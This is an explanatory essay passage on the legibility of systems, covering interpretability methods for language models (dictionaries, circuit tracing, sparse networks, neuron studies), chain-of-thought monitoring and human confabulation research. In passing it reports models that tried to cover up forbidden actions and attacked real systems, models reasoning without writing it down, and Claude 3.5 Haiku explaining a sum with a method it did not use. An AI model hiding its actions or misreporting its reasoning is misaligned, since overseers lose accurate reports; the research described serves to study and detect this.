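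Other studies measure legibility to different readers, with different results. Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the most accurate model ranked 11th in legibility. More accurate models tended to be less legible, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.39), and a model tied for third in accuracy ranked first in legibility.

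*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) scores reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains every step the person would need. A language model did the scoring and gave five models between 97% and 99.9% of the possible marks for legibility, including 99.2% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's reasoning the least interpretable of four kinds of explanation. The two studies used different tasks and scales, so they don't contradict each other. But a near-perfect score from a language model is weak evidence that people will find a text easy to follow.

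The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Definition | Chess table | Collatz program | Million lines in modules | Network explained by another program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the human window | no | yes, for small numbers | no | no |
| Simulatable | one move, but not the whole table | yes, for small numbers | no | no |
| Decomposable | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Short description | yes | yes | no | no |
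| Quick to check | only with a computer | yes, for one small number | depends on the task | possibly |

None of the definitions picks out a set of systems that people would agree are legible. Whether a system counts as legible under a definition also depends on what the reader wants to know about it. For the Collatz program, it depends almost entirely on whether the reader is asking about one number or all of them.

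### What the standards ask for

Engineers and lawmakers have written definitions that depend on the reader. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers the transparency of autonomous systems such as robots and driverless cars. It sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups of readers: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

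For users, level 1 requires a manual that describes the system's general principles and how it should behave in example situations. At level 2 this material is interactive. At level 3 a user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. At level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to what the user needs to know.

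Thompson's table shows that a system can meet a higher level without meeting a lower one. It lists the best move for every position, which answers the level 4 question perfectly, but nothing in it answers the level 3 question. The levels also mostly describe what the maker must provide, so a robot could reach level 3 with a "why?" button even if most users misunderstood its explanations.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The maker must also supply clear instructions covering the system's accuracy, its limits and the measures for human oversight. The article specifies who must be able to understand the system and roughly what they must understand, but not how long they may take or how often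 they may be wrong.

*VERA* (2026) reports a small experiment that measured both time and error with a dashboard for assessing uses of language models in light of the Act. Ten people answered questions from the raw files and from the dashboard, and the median time per question was 56 seconds with the files and 30 with the dashboard. Three people were slower with the dashboard, and with so few participants the overall difference may be due to chance (p = 0.064). The two strongest readers got five of six questions right either way and took roughly half as long with the dashboard. One weak reader went from no correct answers to two but took 20 seconds longer. If the pattern holds up in larger studies, the same tool helps some readers answer faster and others answer more accurately, so a definition of legibility needs to include both time and error.

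### A definition with five places

A workable definition therefore has five blanks to fill in: the reader, the question, the level of description, the time and tools, and the tolerated error. A system S is legible to a reader R, for a question Q, at level L, with time and tools T and tolerated error ε, if

P(R answers Q correctly at level L, using S and T) ≥ 1 − ε

The probability is the share of correct answers that readers like R would give over many cases of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues specified most of the definition's terms. Their readers were contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers did not set a tolerated error, but they measured how often the contractors were wrong.

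Guessing gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, so allowing an error ε of 0.5 would make every system legible. Testers also have to include wrong answers from the system, because a reader who accepts everything will look perfect if all the answers are right. Readers may already know the answer, so a good test compares them with similar people who can't see the system.

The level matters because one question can have true answers at several levels, as with the chess program that lost its queen. The reader's answer must also be true of the machine. A plausible story about how a network reached its output doesn't count as correct, even if it came from another program that is usually right about the output.

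The four systems then come out as legible for some questions and not for others.

| System | Legible | Not legible |
|---|---|---|
| Chess table | to anyone, for "which move comes next?", in a minute with an index | to a chess master, for "what is the plan?", during a game |
| Collatz program | to a schoolchild, for "what follows 27?", in a minute | to any mathematician so far, for "does it always stop?" |
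| Million lines in modules | to a programmer, for "which module adds the tax?", in an hour with a search tool | to the same programmer, for "can any input make it fail?", with almost no error allowed |
| Network explained by another program | possibly to a contractor, for "is this answer right?", in 45 seconds with some error | to the same contractor, for "how did the network get it?" |

Legibility defined this way depends on the reader, but it is still objective, just as solubility is objective even though salt dissolves in water and not in oil. Once somebody has filled in the five blanks, an experiment can settle whether the system is legible, and people who disagree about the result can repeat it. Lipton's "reasonable time" was subjective only because he didn't give a number.

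The definition also allows some comparisons that hold for every reader. Suppose two copies of the shopkeeper's program are identical except that one uses the accurate names `front` and `back` where the other uses `a` and `b`. The copy with accurate names is at least as legible for every question, because readers can ignore the names. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way because each is more legible for some readers or questions, so comparing them requires specifying the reader and the question.

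A more serious objection is that people can fill in the definition's blanks to suit themselves. A company might test its product on its own engineers with easy questions, much as an archive can meet its standard by choosing a narrow group of readers. The definition can't prevent this, but it makes the choice visible, so a regulator can ask why the readers were engineers when the decisions affect loan applicants.

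Readers' accuracy also can't be measured when the correct answer is unknown, such as when nobody knows how a large network reaches its answers. Testing on networks built from known programs partly avoids this problem, but a tool that works on those may still fail on a trained network.

### What legibility costs

The best-known use of "legibility" outside computing comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) argues that governments simplify the things they want to read. In the late eighteenth century, forestry officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber their forests would yield. Natural forests were hard to measure because they contained trees of many kinds and ages, so foresters cleared them and planted straight rows of a single species, mostly Norway spruce, all the same age. The new trees were easy to count and at first very profitable.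 The second generation grew much worse, because the clearing had also removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that kept the soil healthy and limited pests and storm damage.

Scott's example is about changing a thing to make it readable rather than finding a better way to read it. The translator in Kim and Lee's experiment did not change the solver, while the 2024 training changed the model that solved the problems and made it less accurate than it could have been.

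Demands for explicit reasons can waste skill in a similar way. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had two main parts. One searched through possible sequences of moves, which people can read. The other was a neural network, trained on a huge number of games, that judged how promising a position was. No short argument could reproduce that judgement. If AlphaGo had relied more on search and less on the network, it would have been easier to follow but played worse. Likewise, a Go master who played only the moves they could best justify to a beginner would play much worse.

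Under pressure to explain, people may also invent reasons. An experienced teacher might feel that a course won't suit a student and, when pressed, cite a study they read about the day before. If somebody shows that the study was poor, the teacher may drop a judgement that actually came from watching hundreds of students. One way to detect an invented reason is to refute it. If the person doesn't change their mind, it probably wasn't what persuaded them. The teacher would do better to describe the experience behind the feeling and how often similar feelings have proved right. That doesn't make the judgement legible, but it gives others evidence of its reliability.

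Accepting judgements that nobody can examine has drawbacks too. The blogger Elizabeth argues that being easy to check is a virtue separate from being correct. Her example is a precise but made-up figure for England's economic output in 1700, presented with a method and tax records as its source. The figure is wrong, but a reader could quickly find that out. The claim "Historically, England was rich" is closer to the truth but much harder to argue with. Michie and Johnston likewise want people to be able to inspect and refute a machine's decisions, so that an officer warned of incoming missiles can ask what the warning is based on before acting.

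The effort it takes to understand a system also depends on the reader, and readers can learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for unfamiliar chess concepts in the internal workings of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts and found positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried some of these positions and studied AlphaZero's choices, and all four then did better on other positions that involved the same concepts.

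Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also kept only concepts they could first teach to another chess program, so the experiment does not show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn. But it does show that people can learn some of what looks like inexpressible machine judgement.

Something similar happened with Thompson's table. After Berliner and Day failed, the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to beat the program within the 50 moves that tournament rules allow, and he failed too. He then studied the ending and won a rematch on the 50th move.

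## Neural networks: every number visible, little understood

Walter Browne could learn from the chess table because each entry gave the move to play in a particular position. Anyone with access can also read the numbers in a trained neural network, but nobody decided what any of them should mean.

The numbers are the network's weights. A network consists of simple units, also called neurons, in a series of layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. If a unit receives 2 and 3 and its weights are 4 and −1, the total is 8 − 3 = 5, which is the unit's activation. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay the same after training. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through its layers and produces a probability for each possible next token, which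 is a word or part of a word.

Several companies publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads them and has a computer with enough memory can record every activation in a run, change any number and run the model again. But a person reading one weight per second, day and night, would need about 2,200 years to get through a model with 70 billion weights, and the largest models have trillions. Size is only part of the problem. In a million lines of good code, a programmer can still find the module that adds the tax, but nobody divided a neural network's work into labelled modules.

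### A known procedure that produces an unknown one

Engineers understand very well how they train a network. The main stage for a language model has four steps:

1. Give the network some text and have it assign probabilities to the next token.
2. Calculate the loss, L, which is higher the less probability the network gave to the token that actually came next.
3. For each weight w, calculate how fast the loss would rise if w increased slightly. This slope is ∂L/∂w.
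4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. If the slope is 3 and η is 0.01, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.47. Engineers repeat this over an enormous amount of text, then adjust the weights in much the same way to reward good answers.

These steps include nothing about grammar, geography or arithmetic, so any method the network has for dealing with them developed because it lowered the loss. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training to evolution, whose principles are simple but whose organisms are very intricate. In Creel's terms, the engineers have functional transparency for the training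 program but not for the network it produces. No one ever knew how the trained network worked, unlike the military programs that worried Weizenbaum, which became incomprehensible when their programmers left.

### Three concepts in two units

An obvious first step is to pick one unit and look at the inputs that make it most active. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A unit in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

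The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept is then a pattern across several units, and each unit belongs to several patterns. The small adding network that stored a subtotal and a third number across the same two units was a milder case. Two units can hold two values without loss, so a tester could recover both exactly, but storing three concepts in two units loses some information.

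Suppose a network has to record whether a text mentions dogs, boats or tax. It adds 1 to unit 1 for dogs and 1 to unit 2 for boats, and subtracts 1 from both units for tax. Later layers read the dog score from unit 1 and the boat score from unit 2. They get the tax score by adding the two units, halving the total and reversing the sign. A topic counts as present only if its score is positive.

| Text mentions | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Later layers recover |
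|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 0 | dogs |
| boats | 0 | 1 | boats |
| tax | −1 | −1 | tax |
| dogs and boats | 1 | 1 | dogs and boats |
| dogs and tax | 0 | −1 | tax, at half strength |
| all three | 0 | 0 | nothing |

The scheme works well as long as few texts mention tax together with dogs or boats. Varied text contains many concepts that rarely occur together, so a network that learns from it can gain a lot from such sharing and lose little. But an inspector who looks only at unit 1 and finds a 0 can't tell whether the text is about boats, about dogs and tax, or about none of these.

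### Learned dictionaries

If the concepts are patterns across units, researchers can look for the patterns. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which is in effect a learned dictionary:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations in one layer.
2. Train a second network to rebuild each record from a much longer list of numbers, almost all of which must be zero for any one text. Each place in the list is a "feature".
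3. Collect the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a label.
4. Raise or lower the feature in the running model to see whether the output changes as the label suggests.

In the two-unit example, a dictionary with three features could recover dogs, boats and tax, because most texts mention only one of them.

The method had early successes in 2023, including finding a feature for God in a model with just 512 neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the disappointment that followed in 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different dictionaries for the same model. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. One labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, dictionaries generally did no better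 than simpler methods.

Dictionaries also lose information. Researchers can measure the loss by replacing a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model performs. In 2024 the researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that replacing one layer this way usually left a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought this seemed true but considered the conversion into computing power difficult.

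There are too many features for people to label by hand. A large dictionary can have 30 million, and labeling them at one minute each would take a person about 250 working years. Researchers therefore have other language models write the labels, which helps explain how a vague feature can get a precise label.

### Tracing a circuit

A dictionary lists parts without showing how they work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name, in which researchers try to follow the steps from one prompt to one answer.

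A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information from one place in the text to another, and the layers between them, which process the information at each place. The researchers train a substitute for the processing layers, built from features that are mostly zero. They then run a prompt through this replacement model and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They remove the minor contributions and group similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the computation. To test whether the original model behaves as the diagram predicts, they suppress or swap features in it.

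Lindsey and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, using a dictionary of 30 million features. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the model was not relying only on a memorised sentence. A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin also operated. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

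This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, because the test changed the original model and not only its replacement. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they write that even the successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The diagrams also take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model moved information from one place rather than another.

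*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* estimates that each diagram takes a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of cases. To study a particular prompt, they add the missing amounts back in as "error nodes", which correct the totals but which nobody can interpret.

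### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" and found two parallel paths. One estimates the total at roughly 92. The other deals only with the last digits. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for totals ending in 5.

The model needs both paths to get the answer. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer, so the model answers 95. The last-digit feature also becomes active when no sum is written out, as when the model works out the year of a journal issue from its volume number.

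When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method people learn at school, and it gives 95, but the diagram contains no step in which the model carries a 1. The model uses the rough estimate, rather than a carry, to rule out 85.

Anthropic's explanation is that the two abilities come from different parts of the training text. The model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but it had to find its own way of getting the answers right. Nothing in step 4 of the training procedure makes the explanation match the method. The paths are a hypothesis the researchers drew from the replacement model, and other explanations might fit the original model too. Still, anyone who relied on the written explanation would learn a correct way to do the sum but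 be wrong about how the model did it.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

Researchers use dictionaries and circuit tracing to try to untangle a finished network, but they can also train a network that has fewer tangles from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using language models trained only on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit could therefore connect to only a few others, which makes a network less likely to spread a concept across many units.

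Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the models depended on it.

One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, either single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit is positive at either kind of quotation mark, so it records where the mark is. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value from there to the end of the text. The sign of that value determines which mark comes next.

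A second circuit predicts whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the text so far is 10 tokens long. A nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the circuit gets both right.

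Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. With two opening brackets among 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, so the model should treat the nested list as flat. It did, and long lists also fooled ordinary networks of similar ability. Adding an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list made the model treat the list as nested. Predicting failures that nobody had seen is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram.

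The researchers explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The quotation circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to trace. The bracket circuit's main parts have 283, and the simplified account leaves out parts with 1,217 more.

Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest models. They hope instead to use them to understand ordinary models, and in early experiments they trained translations between the two. Changing a sparse model's record of the type of quotation mark, for example, made the linked ordinary model much more likely to choose the other type.

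Later, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether each connection's weight has an explanation of its own. Many nonzero weights did, far more than in ordinary networks, where one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

### Were single units readable all along?

In 2026 several researchers returned to studying individual neurons in ordinary networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a computation takes no more active neurons than active features from a learned dictionary, so researchers can trace circuits directly through the neurons.

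In October, Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the cat-and-car unit, went further. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He looked at the cat-and-car images again and saw that the unit responds to V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and pointed flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a unit starts with one meaning and gains related ones. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

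Cammarata treats each unit's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a published language model, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

An earlier project of Cammarata's at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable in 2023, but it used a different model and measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same GPT-2 XL model have one main meaning. Better tools and a looser criterion both contributed to the increase, and nobody has separated their effects.

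*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the program is John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is John's. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

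Clean units alone don't make a network legible. In the two-unit example, each pole of a unit stands for one topic: unit 1 is high for dogs and low for tax, and unit 2 is high for boats and low for tax. By Cammarata's count that network is perfectly clean, yet its units still don't show the dogs in a text about dogs and tax. Nanda also worries that a unit for pointed objects may be harmless alone but play a part in a harmful plan when active together with a unit for socks. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

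A reader would also have a lot of units to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 published models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needs about 20 times as many per token. Even if every unit had a perfect label, explaining how a model processed a single token would take longer as models grew.

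### From full understanding to narrower questions

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that people outside the field are right to be concerned that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". But he was hopeful that recent advances would let researchers understand models before they became overwhelmingly powerful.

Two leading research teams have since moved away from trying to understand whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has concentrated on research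 that could help with AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and on new ways of describing models at different levels.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with failure. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before answering, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

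To answer these questions, researchers need tools that can read a few important values from a running model without explaining all of it. One is the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a middle layer would, on average, affect the words the model later produces, and uses this to translate the layer's activations into words. For the Dallas prompt, a good lens would show "Texas" somewhere in the middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds such intermediate values more reliably.

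Cammarata still thinks researchers should try to understand the whole network. He compares it to a crossword, where each answer makes its neighbours easier, so explaining everything may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers Cammarata's essay an important advance but doubts it means that interpretability will soon be solved.

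Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, even a complete explanation of how such a model works would be too long to read.

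## How opaque human thinking is

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using one method, then wrote an explanation that described another. People also give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer, and psychologists have studied this for half a century. Psychologists can ask people to report their own thoughts, or they can try to work out those thoughts by watching what people do or examining their brains.

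People cannot feel their own neurons at work. The psychologist George Miller gave an example of a subtler gap in their access to their own thinking. People asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once, but when asked how they found it, they can only say that it just came to them. A March 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber applies Humphreys's notion of opacity to such cases. Other people's minds are often opaque to us in his sense, and our own partly are too, since we may know what went in and what came out without being able to follow the steps between.

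Choices and judgements seem different, because most people can easily explain why they like a friend or took a job. Researchers disagree about whether people get these explanations by looking inward.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people mostly can't observe the mental processes behind their own judgments. In their best-known study, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

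In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later answered questions such as what detergent they could name. Memorising the pairs raised the share of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could still recite them.

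Nisbett also ran an experiment with Nancy Bellows that compared people's accounts of themselves with guesses by outsiders. Participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed what effect such details would have.

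| Rating | Participants' estimates and the real effects (correlation) | Participants' estimates and observers' guesses (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were right about intelligence, but observers were just as accurate, and both groups were wrong about the other ratings in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves with theories about what usually causes what, and that they largely share these theories with the people around them. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that her worst enemies weren't there. Her answer may well be correct, but by this account she didn't get it by observing her own mind.

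The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, so one unusual detail could change it a lot, and an average can't show whether any individual knew their own reasons. Critics who reanalysed the data found signs that participants did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that people might sometimes be accurate, for example if they were coached or interrupted in the middle of a decision.

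### Defending a choice nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group was mistaken about its reasons, but rarely that a particular person was. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give each person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

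People noticed 13% of the 354 switches at once, and no more than 26% even counting everything they mentioned later. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the ones they had. Some explanations cited features that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might praise her dark hair. Others could only have been about the face they had chosen, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

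Later experiments reproduced choice blindness at very different strengths. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people at a computer in Singapore noticed 16.9% of switched faces at once. Shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea caught no more than a third of the switches. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that participants detected 40.5% of 264 changes when researchers altered their ratings instead of their choices. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants spotted 18.9% of switched identifications immediately and 60.9% at some point.

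The last pair of figures suggests that people may notice more than they say. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. They switched the pictures by computer instead of sleight of hand, and showed each switched picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation. With colour photographs, 41 people reported 56% of the switches. After the researchers revealed the trick, they correctly identified 83% of the switches they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at those pictures. Ten people reported no switches during the experiment. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them.

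If that is what usually happens, choice blindness has more to do with politeness than with self-knowledge. But when Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, closer to the 2005 experiment, people later identified only 29% of the switches they hadn't reported. Their pupils still widened, which shows that their nervous systems registered something, but not that they knew what it was. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment ruled out fear of speaking up. Gabriel Vogel found in a Lund University thesis that people miss false feedback even when told to look for it. So some of the blindness seems to be real, but the 13% figure probably exaggerates it.

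Explaining a choice can also change a person's preferences and attitudes. In a study in Singapore, people's preferences moved towards the faces they thought they had chosen, but the change lasted minutes and was gone days or weeks later. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* cites a survey in which switching people's answers to moral questions changed their attitudes for longer.

### An explanation from the wrong half of the brain

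Neuroscientists have studied a few people in whom the part of the brain that explains an action had no access to the action's cause. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two halves. Each half controls the opposite hand and receives input from the opposite side of the visual field, and the left half usually controls speech.

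Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed a split-brain patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. He then chose matching cards, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The hemisphere that could speak had not seen the snow, so the honest answer to a question about the shovel was "I don't know". Instead, as *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts, he began "Oh, that's simple" and said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up plausible stories to explain what the person does.

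Newer work casts some doubt on the idea that split-brain patients have two completely separate minds. *Visual integration across fixation* notes that these patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in their field of view, and can point to it with either hand. In one patient, DDC, quick automatic processing seemed split, while deliberate judgement seemed unified. The shovel story shows that a person can sincerely and fluently explain an action without any access to its cause, but not how often this happens in people whose hemispheres are connected.

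### Do we only interpret ourselves?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks it happens all the time. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he argues that people know their own thoughts in the same way as they know other people's, by interpretation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a mental system for working out what others think, and they use the same system on themselves.
2. This system receives only sensory material, such as sights, sounds and bodily feelings, along with mental images and inner speech.
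3. Judgements, decisions and intentions are not sensory, so they never appear in that material.
4. People therefore have to infer their own judgements, decisions and intentions.

In Carruthers's view, a woman who hears herself silently say "I'll take the early train" takes the sentence to express a decision, but she does not observe the decision itself. She makes this inference so fast that it feels like direct knowledge. Carruthers uses the confabulation experiments as evidence, since people who interpret themselves should make the same kinds of mistake as people who interpret strangers.

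Russell Hurlburt's research is the most direct challenge to step 3. He has people carry a beeper and note what was in their minds just before it went off. In about a fifth of samples, they describe a definite thought that came without words or images. Carruthers can reply that they inferred from the situation what they must have been thinking. It's hard to imagine an observation he couldn't explain this way, which shows how flexible the theory is but is also a reason to be wary of it.

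Carruthers accepts that people have fairly direct knowledge of their own sensations, but another philosopher, Eric Schwitzgebel, doubts even that. In 1942, about 71% of 277 American students said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel gave the same questionnaire to 124 students in 2001, fewer than a fifth said so. He finds it implausible that dreams changed that much, and suspects that people described them by analogy with the films of their day. He also points out that most people wrongly believe they see a wide area clearly. Anyone can test this by staring straight ahead while somebody slowly brings a playing card in from the side. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre of their view before they can recognise its suit.

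### Asking at the right time and in the right way

The psychologist Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought that people misreport their own thinking because of the questions they are asked. From 1980 they argued that people can accurately report what they are currently attending to, as long as they don't try to explain it. For example, someone adding 36 and 59 aloud by the school method will mention 15 and a carried 1, while someone who adds 60 to 36 and subtracts 1 will mention 96. An investigator can check such a report against how long the person takes and what mistakes they make.

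In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested whether thinking aloud disturbs thinking by combining 94 comparisons of people who thought aloud with people who worked silently. Across almost 3,500 participants, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance. Asking people to explain their thoughts usually improved their results, so asking for reasons changes the process it is supposed to reveal. People thinking aloud also can't report steps that never reach their attention, such as how they recalled a maiden name.

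In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks set four conditions for a fair test of whether people know what influenced their decisions. Outside pressures, such as a wish to look sensible, must not affect the answers. The questions must be about what actually drove the decision, and people must answer them as soon as possible after deciding, with the same cues present. Newell and Shanks think much of the famous research, including the stockings study, fails these conditions.

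People usually look at such a row from left to right. If they prefer each pair to the previous one whenever it is no worse, and the pairs are identical, they will always choose the last. They are choosing by quality and are right to say so. Newell and Shanks compare the claim that position unconsciously influenced the choice with the claim that a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

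The shoppers may have been right that they were judging quality, but that doesn't explain why they preferred one of four identical pairs. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that researchers have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. No one knows whether the shoppers used the rule, because the interviewers didn't ask.

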